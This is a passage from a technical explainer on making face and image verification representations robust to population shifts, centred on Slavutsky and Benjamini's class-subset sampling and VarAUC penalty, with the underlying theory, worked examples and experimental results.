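where $y$ is 1 if the photographs show the same person and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is a chosen margin. Suppose the margin is 1. Two photographs of one person at a distance of 0.3 have a loss of 0.09. Two photographs of different people at the same distance have a loss of 0.49, which falls to zero once they are at least 1 apart.

Slavutsky and Benjamini judge a representation by its *AUC*, the probability that a random same-class pair is closer together than a random different-class pair:

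$$\text{AUC} = P\left(d_{\text{same}} < d_{\text{different}}\right)$$

If two same-class pairs have distances of 0.1 and 0.3, and two different-class pairs have distances of 0.2 and 0.6, then the same-class pair has the smaller distance in three of the four comparisons, and the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing representations, although a working system has to set one.

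### Error rates in different populations

Face recognition systems make more mistakes in some populations than in others. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The rate of false matches, where an algorithm identifies two different people as the same person, often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of missed matches, where it fails to recognize that two photographs show the same person, usually differed by a factor of less than three.

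False matches on good photographs from applications for immigration benefits were most common for people from East Asia, East Africa and West Africa, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. But some algorithms developed in China had low false-match rates on East Asian faces. This suggests that the training population matters, if developers train mostly on faces from their own region.

*An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) had found a similar pattern. It combined the scores of eight algorithms from Western countries, and separately those of five from East Asia. At the strict thresholds that security systems use, the Western combination was more accurate on Caucasian faces and the East Asian combination on East Asian faces. In a smaller test across all thresholds, both were more accurate on Caucasian faces, but the difference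 was much larger for the Western combination.

Neither study controlled the algorithms' training data, so neither can show that the training population caused the differences. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that tracks newer algorithms, lists under-representation in the training images as one possible cause of differences in false matches.

Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, controlled the training classes. They used pictures of birds, cars and products, and always tested on classes absent from training. They made the training and test sets increasingly different by swapping whole classes between them and later removing some. As the difference grew, performance fell steadily for every method and dataset they tried.

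They also found that in two of the three standard benchmarks, the usual training and test classes are almost as alike as random samples from one population. High scores on those two benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a representation will work in a new population. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) notes that research on unseen classes, known as *zero-shot learning*, typically does not assume any shift.

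### A model with two types of class

Slavutsky and Benjamini assume that only the frequency of a hidden attribute changes between populations, as in the hair-colour example. A new camera at the door would break this assumption because it would change everyone's photographs. EmBER relies on a similar idea, since its environments differ only in how common each hidden state is.

In their model, the attribute has two values, so there are two types of class. One type forms the majority in training and the other forms the majority in use. Each class has a centre $c$, and its examples $z$ are scattered around that centre:

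$$c \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_a), \qquad z \mid c \sim \mathcal{N}(c, \nu_z I)$$

The variance $\nu_z$ measures how much examples of one class differ. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma_a$ gives the variance between the centres of classes of type $a$ on each dimension. The dimensions form three blocks:

- On the shared dimensions, the centres of both types have variance $\nu_0$.
- On the majority's dimensions, the majority's centres have a large variance $\nu^+$ and the minority's have a small variance $\nu^-$.
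- On the minority's dimensions, the two variances are the other way round.

The model requires $\nu^- < \nu_z \leq \nu_0 < \nu^+$, so each type's classes are well separated along that type's own dimensions and hardly separated along the other type's. In faces, for example, eyebrow shade might vary widely among people of one type but little among people of the other.

The expected squared difference between two examples of the same class is $2\nu_z$ on any dimension. For examples of two different classes $i$ and $j$, it is $2\nu_z + \nu_i + \nu_j$, where $\nu_i$ and $\nu_j$ are the variances between class centres for each class's type. The table gives the results for $\nu_z = 1$, $\nu_0 = 1$, $\nu^+ = 2$ and $\nu^- = 0.1$.

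| Pair | Shared dimensions | Majority's dimensions | Minority's dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two majority classes | 4 | 6 | 2.2 |
| One class of each type | 4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Two minority classes | 4 | 2.2 | 6 |

### Why ordinary training favours the majority

Suppose that 90% of the training classes belong to the majority type and 10% to the minority type. If a developer draws pairs of different classes at random, 81% of the pairs contain two majority classes and 18% contain one class of each type. Only 1% contain two minority classes, and these are the pairs that could be used to train the network to tell minority classes apart.

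Averaged over all these different-class pairs, the squared difference is 5.62 on each of the majority's dimensions, 4 on each shared dimension and 2.58 on each of the minority's. For same-class pairs, it is 2 on every dimension. Giving weight to any dimension therefore pushes same-class pairs apart by the same amount, but different-class pairs move apart by 3.62 more than that on a majority dimension and only 0.58 more on a minority one. ERM minimises the average loss, so it favours the majority's dimensions.

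Slavutsky and Benjamini study this with a simple representation that multiplies each dimension $k$ by a weight $w_k$. The distance between two examples is then

$$d = \sum_k w_k^2\,(z_{ik} - z_{jk})^2$$

They also remove the cut-off from the contrastive loss, so the loss penalises different-class pairs that are further apart than the margin as well as those that are closer. This lets them calculate the best weights exactly.

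With five shared dimensions, ten for each type, a margin of 1, and equal numbers of same-class and different-class pairs, the best squared weights are about 0.0095 for each majority dimension, 0.0086 for each shared one, and 0.0020 for each minority one, so a majority dimension counts 4.7 times as much as a minority one. The average distance is 0.32 between examples of the same class, 0.79 between examples of different majority classes, and 0.50 between examples of different minority classes.

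Most biometric systems apply one fixed threshold to everyone, as Grother and colleagues stress. If a system with these weights accepted every pair closer than 0.5, it would reject about 5% of same-class pairs of either type. It would wrongly accept about 14% of pairs from two majority classes, but more than half of pairs from two minority classes. Only the false-match rate differs because the distance between two examples of one class does not depend on the class's type. NIST also found much larger differences in false matches than in missed ones, though real photographs can differ between groups in ways that the model leaves out.

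The next table gives approximate AUCs for the ERM weights and two alternatives. In the second column, the proportions of the two types are reversed, so only 10% of classes belong to the type that was the majority in training.

| Representation | AUC in the training population | AUC after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| ERM weights | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Equal weights on all dimensions | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Shared dimensions only | 0.77 | 0.77 |

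Slavutsky and Benjamini conclude that a robust representation should prioritise the shared dimensions. The example supports giving these dimensions weight but not relying on them alone, because five dimensions carry too little information. Equal weights lower AUC by one point in the training population and avoid the entire drop after the reversal. ERM still does not choose equal weights, because its objective does not reward good performance on pairs that are rare in training.

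### Proposition 1

Slavutsky and Benjamini state the general result as their Proposition 1. Let $d_1$ be the number of majority dimensions and $d_2$ the number of minority dimensions, and let $\bar w_1^2$ and $\bar w_2^2$ be the average squared weights in the two blocks at the minimum of the expected training loss. If the majority type makes up more than half of the training classes, and if

$$h_l < \frac{d_2+2}{d_1+2} < h_u$$

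then

$$d_2\,\bar w_2^2 \;\leq\; d_1\,\bar w_1^2$$

The limits $h_l$ and $h_u$ depend on the share of the majority type and on the four variances. When the condition holds, the majority's dimensions receive at least as much total squared weight as the minority's.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the worked example, equal numbers of dimensions do not satisfy it, but the majority type's dimensions still get 4.7 times the weight. Slavutsky and Benjamini also plot the solution for ten dimensions of each type, and it favours the dimensions of whichever type makes up more than half of the training classes.

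The exact limits are unreliable because the published proof wrongly doubles one of the variance terms when deriving the weights. But the formula for the expected loss is correct, and minimising it directly supports the conclusion. Even when the minority has 22 dimensions instead of ten, the majority's ten dimensions get about 3.6 times as much total squared weight as the minority's.

The proposition covers only a weighted distance and a loss without the cut-off, so it does not prove that a deep network trained on photographs behaves the same way. But the cause it identifies, a shortage of pairs from two minority classes, does not depend on either simplification.

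### From new classes to two fixed ones

IRM, V-REx and CLOvE assume that the classes stay the same between training and use, so it is not obvious that they can help here. Slavutsky and Benjamini make them applicable by treating the pair, instead of the single photograph, as the input:

$$x_{ij} = (z_i, z_j), \qquad y_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_i = c_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

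There are now only two classes, "same" and "different", and both occur in training and in use, however many new people are added. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) also defines verification as a two-class task on pairs of images. The idea predates deep learning for faces. *Person Re-identification by Local Maximal Occurrence Representation and Metric Learning* (2014) describes earlier methods that replaced the many classes of face recognition with two kinds of difference, those between images of the same person and those between images of different people.

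A change in the population now changes the distribution of pairs given their label. If $\rho$ is the share of classes of the first type, the pairs labelled "different" follow

$$p(x \mid y=0) = \rho^2 p_{11}(x) + 2\rho(1-\rho)\,p_{12}(x) + (1-\rho)^2 p_{22}(x)$$

Here $p_{11}$ is the distribution of pairs from two different classes of the first type, $p_{22}$ is the corresponding distribution for the second type, and $p_{12}$ is the distribution of pairs with one class of each type. Under the hidden-attribute assumption, these three distributions never change, so the population affects the formula only through $\rho$. When $\rho$ drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the share of pairs from two classes of the second type rises from 1% to 81%. The pairs labelled "same" change too, because more of them show classes of the second type.

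This has the form of domain shift, in which the classes are fixed and $p(x \mid y)$ changes. Each value of $\rho$ defines an environment, and the terms from the cow example apply. The difference between two examples on the shared dimensions is an invariant feature, since its average square is 2 for "same" and 4 for "different" at every $\rho$. The difference on the majority's dimensions is a spurious feature, since its average square for "different" is 5.62 in training but 2.58 after the reversal. A difference of a given size on those dimensions is therefore no longer the same evidence for "different".

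In the cow example, grass can become a sign of a camel. In verification, different classes remain at least slightly further apart than examples of one class on every dimension, so the spurious feature gets weaker without reversing. A penalty that removed it completely would therefore discard useful information. With equal weights, a representation can keep both types' dimensions and still perform equally well when the types' proportions are reversed.

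The full training set has only one value of $\rho$, so a penalty's environments still have to come from small samples of the training classes.

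## Building environments from small samples of classes

A large random sample of classes has almost the same mix of types as the population it comes from, but a small sample often has a very different one. Slavutsky and Benjamini use this to build environments when nobody has recorded the attribute that defines these types. They repeatedly draw small sets of training classes, treat each set as an environment, and penalise the network if it separates classes better in some sets than in others.

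### Three classes out of six

Their illustration has six classes, A to F, of which D and F belong to the minority type. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six classes.

| Minority classes in the subset | Number of subsets | Minority share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither D nor F | 4 | 0 |
| One of them | 12 | 1/3 |
| Both | 4 | 2/3 |

The minority type makes up a third of the full set but is the majority in a fifth of the subsets. The developer doesn't need to know that D and F have anything in common. If A and B shared some other attribute, four of the same 20 subsets would contain both, so the mix of that attribute would vary across the subsets too.

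The minority share varies less across larger subsets. If 10% of a large collection of classes belong to the minority, the minority share has a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across random subsets of two classes, 9.5 points across subsets of ten and 3 points across subsets of 100.

### The training loop

Each training iteration of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw $n$ subsets $S_1, \dots, S_n$, each containing $k$ different classes.
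2. For every class in a subset, draw $r$ pairs of examples from that class. Then draw $r$ pairs that combine an example from that class with an example from another class in the same subset.
3. For each subset $S_l$, compute the average loss $L_l$ over its $2rk$ pairs, along with whatever quantity the penalty compares.
4. Combine those quantities into the penalty $R$ and update the network's weights:

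$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} L_l(\theta) + \lambda R(S_1, \dots, S_n)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The next iteration starts with new subsets. With 68 subsets of two classes and $r = 5$, each iteration uses 1,360 pairs.

The method can use any penalty designed for recorded environments, including IRM, V-REx and CLOvE. Slavutsky and Benjamini draw equal numbers of same-class and different-class pairs for simplicity, but the method allows other proportions.

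Pairs of minority classes remain as rare after grouping as before. If 10% of classes are in the minority, about 1% of two-class subsets contain two minority classes, the same share as among random pairs of different classes from the full training set. Without the penalty, and with equal numbers of examples per class, the method therefore minimises nearly the same average loss as ERM. Grouping provides a separate measurement for each small set of classes, and the penalty compares these measurements.

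### How many subsets are needed

The network can learn to separate minority classes from each other only if at least one subset contains two of them. Slavutsky and Benjamini calculate how many subsets to draw so that at least one does with probability $1 - \alpha$.

Suppose there are $N_c$ training classes and a share $\rho_{\min}$ of them belong to the minority. The number of other classes is then $M = \lceil(1-\rho_{\min})N_c\rceil$. A subset of $k$ classes contains no minority class with probability $\phi_0$ and exactly one with probability $\phi_1$:

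$$\phi_0 = \frac{\binom{M}{k}}{\binom{N_c}{k}}, \qquad \phi_1 = \frac{\rho_{\min}N_c\binom{M}{k-1}}{\binom{N_c}{k}}$$

The second formula counts the ways to choose one minority class and $k-1$ others. In the six-class example, $\phi_0$ is 4/20 and $\phi_1$ is $2 \times 6/20 = 12/20$, as in the table. All $n$ subsets lack a pair of minority classes with probability $(\phi_0+\phi_1)^n$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives

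$$n \approx \frac{\log \alpha}{\log(\phi_0 + \phi_1)}$$

For two-class subsets of a large collection with a 10% minority, $\phi_0$ is about 0.81 and $\phi_1$ about 0.18. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula gives $\log 0.5 / \log 0.99$, or about 69 subsets. Slavutsky and Benjamini used 68 in their simulations. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.05 would require about 298 subsets.

When $\alpha$ is 0.5, about half of the iterations include no pair of minority classes. Each iteration draws new subsets, so the chance that ten in a row all lack such a pair is about 0.1%. Such pairs will almost certainly appear during training, so $\alpha$ mainly affects how irregular the training signal is.

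The developer has to choose $\rho_{\min}$, which sets the size of the smallest minority that the method should protect, without knowing the attribute or how common it is. Protecting smaller minorities requires more subsets. For two-class subsets, the required number grows roughly as $1/\rho_{\min}^2$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it is about 277 for a 5% minority and about 6,900 for a 1% minority.

Larger subsets reduce the number needed but have a drawback. The next table assumes a large collection of classes with a 10% minority.

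| Classes per subset | Subsets needed, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Subsets needed, $\alpha = 0.05$ | Chance that most classes in a subset are minority classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 298 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 24 | 105 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 8 | 35 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.015% |

Two subsets of ten classes satisfy the formula about as well as 69 subsets of two. But if a subset of ten contains exactly two minority classes, they form only one of its 45 pairs of classes, so the network could fail on that pair without much effect on the subset's result. The formula counts the subsets that contain a minority pair, even if the pair has little influence there.

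Slavutsky and Benjamini used two-class subsets in all their experiments. All different-class pairs in such a subset are of one kind: two majority classes, two minority classes or one of each. Any new population mixes these three kinds of pair, so it lies within the range of the training environments. Coloured MNIST is harder in this respect because its test environment lies far outside the range of its two training environments.

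### Why equal losses can mislead

V-REx would compare the average loss in each subset. Average loss is a poor guide for verification because the contrastive loss depends on the size of the distances, while accuracy depends on how they are ordered. Slavutsky and Benjamini note that many different-class pairs are easy to separate, so performance soon stops improving even though the distances still vary considerably. Training only on the hardest pairs is a common remedy, but it makes the gradients and losses noisy.

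Three invented subsets show the problem. The margin is 0.5, as in Slavutsky and Benjamini's experiments. The last two columns are explained below.

| Subset | Same-class distances | Different-class distances | Average loss | AUC | Soft AUC, $\beta = 10$ | Soft AUC, $\beta = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.051 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
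| 3 | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.048 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The network ranks every pair correctly in subsets 1 and 2, but its loss is about 40 times as high in subset 2 as in subset 1. V-REx would penalize this difference. The losses in subsets 2 and 3 are almost equal, so V-REx would barely penalize the difference between them, although the network makes ranking errors only in subset 3.

### Soft AUC and the VarAUC penalty

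Slavutsky and Benjamini therefore compare AUC directly. Gradient-based training cannot use AUC itself, because a small change in the distances usually leaves it unchanged. They replace it with *soft AUC*, which gives every comparison of a same-class pair with a different-class pair a score between 0 and 1:

$$\widehat{\text{AUC}}(S_l) = \frac{1}{|D_l^0|\,|D_l^1|}\sum_{u \in D_l^1}\ \sum_{v \in D_l^0} \sigma_\beta(d_v - d_u), \qquad \sigma_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta t}}$$

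The set $D_l^1$ contains the same-class pairs in the subset, and $D_l^0$ contains the different-class pairs. The distances within the two pairs are $d_u$ and $d_v$, and the score is 0.5 when they are equal. As $\beta$ grows, the score approaches 1 for a correct comparison and 0 for a wrong one.

At $\beta = 10$, soft AUC still depends on the size of the gaps, so it is lower for subset 2 than for subset 3. At $\beta = 100$, it is close to the true AUC, but only comparisons with very small gaps provide a useful gradient. For a gap of 0.5, the score differs from 1 by less than $10^{-21}$, so changing the distances slightly has practically no effect on it.

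The new penalty, *VarAUC*, is the variance of soft AUC across the subsets:

$$R_{\text{VarAUC}} = \mathrm{Var}\left(\widehat{\text{AUC}}(S_1), \dots, \widehat{\text{AUC}}(S_n)\right)$$

In practice, Slavutsky and Benjamini minimise the standard deviation rather than the variance, for both VarAUC and V-REx. The standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gaps between subsets, while the variance shrinks with their square, so penalising the variance does little to reduce gaps that are already small.

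This penalty increases the influence of a rare subset. Suppose 67 subsets have an AUC of 0.95 and one subset, with two minority classes, has an AUC of 0.75. Raising the lower AUC by 0.01 reduces the standard deviation by about 0.0012 but increases the average AUC by only 0.00015. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty therefore gives this subset about eight times as much weight as the average AUC would. Lowering all the other AUCs by 0.01 would reduce the standard deviation by the same amount, and only the ordinary loss penalizes that.

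Equal AUCs do not guarantee that one threshold works for every subset. For example, same-class pairs might be at a distance of 0.1 and different-class pairs at 0.3 in one subset, but at 0.4 and 0.8 in another. Both subsets have an AUC of 1, so VarAUC is zero. But a threshold that accepts the same-class pairs in the second subset also accepts the different-class pairs in the first, and the AUC for both subsets together is 0.75. The contrastive loss discourages such differences in scale because it uses one margin for all pairs. A developer would still have to check false matches at the threshold the system uses.

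### Choosing the penalty weight with a made-up attribute

The developer also has to choose $\lambda$ without data from the new population. Choosing it on held-out classes from the training population would favour features that suit the majority, just as using held-out training data favoured colour on Coloured MNIST.

Slavutsky and Benjamini simulated a shift instead. They ranked the examples by their position on the first principal component of the data, the direction along which the examples vary most, and gave the top 10% a made-up attribute. They then searched for the settings that made each method most robust to a shift in this attribute, and used those settings in experiments where a different attribute changed.

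This avoids tuning on the real shift, but it assumes that settings that work for the made-up attribute also work for the real one. The settings may not need to match the shift exactly, since the search gave almost identical results in the simulations for minorities of 5%, 10% and 30%. However, the chosen weight for VarAUC was 1.5 in the simulations and 0.2 for both sets of photographs, so a developer cannot assume that a value from one task will suit another.

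### What the class labels add

The theorem from *ZIN* shows that inputs and labels alone cannot identify the invariant features, which seems to rule out this approach. Slavutsky and Benjamini do not discuss the theorem, so the comparison that follows is not theirs.

The theorem applies if the developer has only pairs of photographs labelled "same" or "different". But the training data also include class labels, which show, for instance, that two pairs both include a photograph of person A. Class labels are thus auxiliary information, and Lin and colleagues mention "some kind of class labels" as a possible auxiliary variable.

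Class labels can also do harm, because two photographs form a "same" pair exactly when their class labels agree. If ZIN could use class labels to divide the pairs in any way, it could put all the "same" pairs in one environment and all the "different" pairs in another. The environment would then determine whether a pair is "same" or "different", and even invariant features would look unstable. Random subsets avoid this problem because each contains equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs, so knowing a pair's subset does not, by itself, help to predict which kind it is.

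ZIN's conditions require a division of the data that exposes every spurious feature and keeps the invariant ones stable. Lin and colleagues tested divisions that fail to do this on simulated data where the spurious relation depended on one of two map coordinates. ZIN's worst test accuracy was 77.2% when it used that coordinate to divide the data, and 16.8% when it used the other, which could not expose the spurious feature. Its worst accuracy was 58.9% when it used the inputs and labels, which can make the invariant feature look unstable.

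Small class subsets help to expose spurious features because their mix of types varies so much, but they also make the invariant features unstable. In the parametric model, the squared difference for "different" pairs on a shared dimension averages 4 over many classes. If two particular people have the same centre on that dimension, it averages only 2, as for "same" pairs, and the dimension does not help to separate them. If their centres are 2.8 apart, or two standard deviations, it averages about 10.

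Larger subsets average out these individual differences and keep the invariant features more stable, but their mix of types also varies less. No subset size fully satisfies both conditions. The method also assumes that only the frequency of the attribute changes between populations, which the data cannot confirm.

### Other ways to create environments from one dataset

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) also builds environments from a single dataset, but without class labels. It reweights the examples according to the model's predictions. One environment might contain only the examples with the lowest predictions. The penalty grows when the mean squared error differs between environments.

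This approach also needs assumptions. The causal predictor passes the test if the noise in the outcome is independent of its predictions, but other predictors can also pass. In the three-variable example from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, all the variables are normally distributed, so in the first environment the least-squares regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$ has the same mean squared error at every prediction level. This regression passes the test although it relies heavily on $X_2$, and its risk is 0.91, compared with 10 for the invariant predictor. Yang and colleagues therefore add an orthogonality condition to identify the causal predictor.

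The two methods also create different kinds of shift. Reweighting examples by the model's predictions changes how common each input is, but not the distribution of outcomes for a given input. Using class subsets changes the probability that a given pair is a "same" pair, because it changes which different-class pairs occur.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a check for constructed environments. A variance penalty can affect the network only if the inputs contain information about which environment they came from. The check measures this information for each input feature and requires at least one feature to provide at least 0.05 nats (about 0.07 bits).

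Class subsets would probably pass this check easily, since a photograph helps to identify the person in it, and therefore the subset it came from. But they would pass even if the hidden attribute had no effect on the network. The check can identify environments that are useless to a penalty, but it cannot show that the environments differ in the right way.

### Differences unrelated to the attribute

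Two-class subsets vary in difficulty mainly because some people look more alike than others. How much of the variation comes from the attribute can be estimated with the parametric model, using the earlier example with five shared dimensions, ten dimensions for each type and a 10% minority. The estimate uses the average distance between examples of the two classes in a subset, which is simpler to analyse than AUC.

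With the ERM weights, this average is largest for pairs of majority classes and smallest for pairs of minority classes. These differences between types account for only about 12% of the variance across two-class subsets, and the rest comes from differences between individual classes of the same type.

When all dimensions have equal weight, the average distance is the same for all three combinations of types. If every weight is 1, it is 102, compared with 50 for examples of the same class. The subsets still differ, with a standard deviation of about 18, so a variance penalty would not be zero even for a representation that treats the two types equally.

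The random choice of photographs adds more noise. With two classes and $r = 5$, a subset has ten same-class pairs and ten different-class pairs, so its AUC is based on 100 comparisons. If one blurred photograph puts a same-class pair further apart than every different-class pair, all ten comparisons involving that same-class pair are wrong and the AUC falls by 0.1.

The penalty thus partly measures noise, but some of this variation may still be useful. AUC cannot exceed 1, so when most subsets are close to 1, the variance comes mostly from subsets that are hard for any reason. The penalty then directs training towards people who are hard to tell apart, and with ERM weights these include many pairs of minority classes. Spreading the weights more evenly can also reduce individual differences. In the example, the standard deviation across subsets falls from 40% of the average gap between different-class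 and same-class distances with the ERM weights to 35% with equal weights.

A large penalty weight is risky for the same reason. Some people look alike, and no representation can make every pair equally easy to separate. If $\lambda$ is too high, the network can reduce the variance only by doing worse on the easy pairs.

### Populations that no subset can represent

Sampling can change how common an attribute is, but it cannot produce values that are absent from the training data. If nobody in the training data has red hair, no subset will contain a red-haired person. One red-haired person is not enough either, because a network cannot learn to tell red-haired people apart without at least two of them. If everyone in the training data is between 20 and 60 years old, some subsets will consist entirely of people near 60, but none will show how 80-year-olds differ from one another.

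Repeated sampling does not add information about a small minority. If ten of 100 training classes belong to the minority, they form only 45 pairs. Thousands of subsets would reuse those pairs, and a large network might memorise the ten people without learning features that work for others like them. Collecting more minority classes would help, but the developer does not know which classes those are, so the practical response is to collect a wider variety of classes.

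Slavutsky and Benjamini tested only attributes with two values and left shifts in several correlated attributes to future work. Such shifts would make small subsets less informative. If two independent attributes each occur in 10% of classes, only 1% of classes have both, and the chance that both classes in a two-class subset have both attributes is one in 10,000. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula then requires about 6,900 subsets per iteration. If the attributes usually occur together, fewer subsets are enough, but the penalty is less able to separate their effects.

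## Experiments on simulated data, butterflies and faces

Slavutsky and Benjamini presented class sampling and the VarAUC penalty at NeurIPS 2024. They tested the method on simulated data and on photographs of faces and butterflies. In each test, they trained a network on a population where one type of class was rare, then measured AUC on new classes from a population where that type was common.

They compared ERM, class sampling alone, and class sampling plus one of four penalties: IRM, CLOvE, V-REx or VarAUC. In each repetition, all the networks started from the same weights and used the same data split. The distance between two examples was half of one minus the cosine similarity of their representations, so it ranged from 0 for representations pointing the same way to 1 for opposite ones. With a margin of 0.5, training stopped pushing examples of different classes apart once their representations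 were at right angles.

No method was tuned on the shift it was tested on. Slavutsky and Benjamini chose the penalty weights using their made-up attribute, based on the first principal component, and ran the search on a single repetition. All methods used the learning rate that worked best for ERM, which puts the penalties at a slight disadvantage.

### Simulated classes

The simulated classes follow the two-type model. Five dimensions are shared, ten separate the majority type's classes, and ten separate the minority type's classes. Extra dimensions separate neither type well. The network is a linear map that turns each example into 16 numbers. After training, the two types swap proportions, so a type that made up 10% of the training classes makes up 90% of the new ones. The table gives the average AUC over ten repetitions.

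| Method | Minority rises from 5% to 95% | From 10% to 90% | From 30% to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no shift | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.913 |
| ERM | 0.731 | 0.808 | 0.883 |
| Class sampling alone | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.882 |
| Sampling with IRM | 0.724 | 0.806 | 0.880 |
| Sampling with CLOvE | 0.745 | 0.807 | 0.878 |
| Sampling with V-REx | 0.729 | 0.811 | 0.880 |
| Sampling with VarAUC | 0.767 | 0.838 | 0.881 |

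VarAUC improved on ERM by 0.036 in the most extreme shift and by 0.030 in the middle one. It lost almost no AUC when the population stayed the same, scoring 0.947 with a 10% minority. CLOvE helped a little in the most extreme shift, and the other methods stayed within 0.007 of ERM throughout.

Nothing helped when the minority made up 30% of the training classes. Then 9% of random different-class pairs contain two minority classes, compared with 1% for a 10% minority, so ERM has many more chances to learn to separate minority classes from each other. The shift is also milder, and ERM lost only 0.030.

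The V-REx result supports the argument that average loss is a poor guide for verification. In the simulations, V-REx penalized the standard deviation of the losses with a weight of 3.0. At that weight, a subset whose loss is one standard deviation above average counts four times as much as one with average loss, and training raises the loss of any subset more than a third of a standard deviation below average. Even this strong penalty changed the AUC by only 0.001 or 0.002 compared with sampling alone in each of the three shifts.

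IRM trained unsteadily. Slavutsky and Benjamini attribute this to noise in its penalty, which uses gradients that vary a lot from one random set of pairs to the next.

They also examined which dimensions the linear map relied on. ERM gave the most weight to the majority's dimensions. VarAUC gave those the least weight and gave more to the shared and minority dimensions, as intended. But the measure is questionable because it adds up a dimension's weights across the 16 outputs before taking the absolute value. A dimension with a weight of +1 in one output and −1 in another would count as unimportant, although both weights affect the distances. The AUC figures are therefore better evidence than the weights.

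A rough calculation, using the squared distance and variances from the earlier worked example, shows how much improvement was possible. A map that keeps the five shared dimensions, all ten of the majority type's and one of the minority type's has an AUC of about 0.95 in the training population and 0.79 after the 10% shift, close to the measured values for ERM. A map that keeps the shared dimensions and five or six for each type has an AUC of about 0.90 in both populations. After the shift, VarAUC achieved about a third of the improvement that this balanced map would bring, but without the balanced map's loss of accuracy in the training population.

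Slavutsky and Benjamini repeated the 10% simulation with six changes, one at a time. They reduced the map's output to four or eight numbers, made the contrast between the two types' variances half or twice as large, and changed the share of different-class pairs to 30% or 70%. VarAUC beat ERM in every case, with p-values of 0.0041 or less after correction for multiple tests. IRM never beat ERM significantly, and CLOvE did so only with the smaller outputs. So the result does not depend on one choice of settings, but all of the data came from the model that motivated the method.

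### Faces and butterflies

The face data came from CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Slavutsky and Benjamini left out people with fewer than three photographs. Blond people made up 5% of the people in training and 95% in the test. The small network had four convolutional blocks and output 32 numbers. Each training iteration used 150 subsets of two people.

The butterfly photographs came from the ETHEC dataset, which has 47,978 pictures of 561 species. The classes were species, and the attribute was each species' family. Slavutsky and Benjamini used two families, Lycaenidae and Nymphalidae, and left out species with fewer than five pictures. Nymphalidae made up 10% of the species in training and 90% in the test. Each iteration used 200 subsets of two species. The network had four fully connected layers and output 16 numbers.

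The next table gives the average AUCs. The p-values come from one-sided paired t-tests of whether a method beat ERM after the shift, and are corrected for multiple tests. For sampling alone, the paper gives p-values but no AUC.

| Method | Faces, no shift | Faces, after shift | p | Butterflies, no shift | Butterflies, after shift | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.826 | 0.666 | – | 0.869 | 0.786 | – |
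| Sampling alone | – | – | 0.0154 | – | – | 0.7677 |
| IRM | 0.843 | 0.659 | 0.6117 | 0.879 | 0.795 | 0.1290 |
| CLOvE | 0.853 | 0.677 | 0.0119 | 0.888 | 0.800 | 0.0383 |
| V-REx | 0.834 | 0.676 | <0.0001 | 0.877 | 0.805 | 0.0383 |
| VarAUC | 0.836 | 0.697 | 0.0058 | 0.872 | 0.838 | 0.0383 |

VarAUC had the highest AUC after both shifts. On faces, ERM placed photographs of two different people closer together than two photographs of the same person in about 33% of comparisons, and VarAUC reduced this to about 30%. Both error rates are too high for a system that controls entry to a building. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can improve a weak network, but it provides little evidence about the much stronger networks used in commercial face recognition.

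The p-values depend on both the size and the consistency of an improvement. On faces, V-REx has a smaller p-value than VarAUC, although it improved AUC by only 0.010 compared with 0.031, because its AUC varied less across repetitions (a standard deviation of 0.004 compared with 0.027). IRM was the least stable, with a standard deviation of 0.087 on faces, so its result there could easily have been several points better or worse.

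### How much of the lost accuracy came back

In the 10% simulation, ERM fell from 0.948 to 0.808 under the shift, and VarAUC recovered 0.030 of that 0.140 loss.

| Test | ERM's loss from the shift | Gain from VarAUC | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 5% minority | 0.217 | 0.036 | 17% |
| Simulation, 10% minority | 0.140 | 0.030 | 21% |
| Simulation, 30% minority | 0.030 | −0.002 | None |
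| Faces | 0.160 | 0.031 | 19% |
| Butterflies | 0.083 | 0.052 | 63% |

In the simulation, the two types are equally easy to separate by design, so the whole loss comes from training on the wrong mix, but this may not be true of photographs. If blond celebrities look more alike than a mixed group does, some of the loss on faces would remain even for a network trained mostly on blond people, and VarAUC would have recovered more than 19% of the avoidable loss. If Nymphalidae are the easier family to tell apart, the avoidable loss on butterflies was larger than 0.083, and the share recovered was lower than 63%. Training a network on the test population's mix, and testing it on other classes from that population, would show how much of each loss was avoidable.

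The number of subsets does not explain why the gain was so much larger on butterflies. With 200 subsets and a 10% minority, more than 80% of the butterfly training iterations include at least one subset with two Nymphalidae species. On faces, with 150 subsets and a 5% minority, only about 31% of iterations include a subset with two blond people, which might have limited the gain. But in the simulation, the gain was slightly larger with a 5% minority than with a 10% minority, even though only about 16% of iterations at 5% include a pair of minority classes.

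### What sampling and the penalty each contributed

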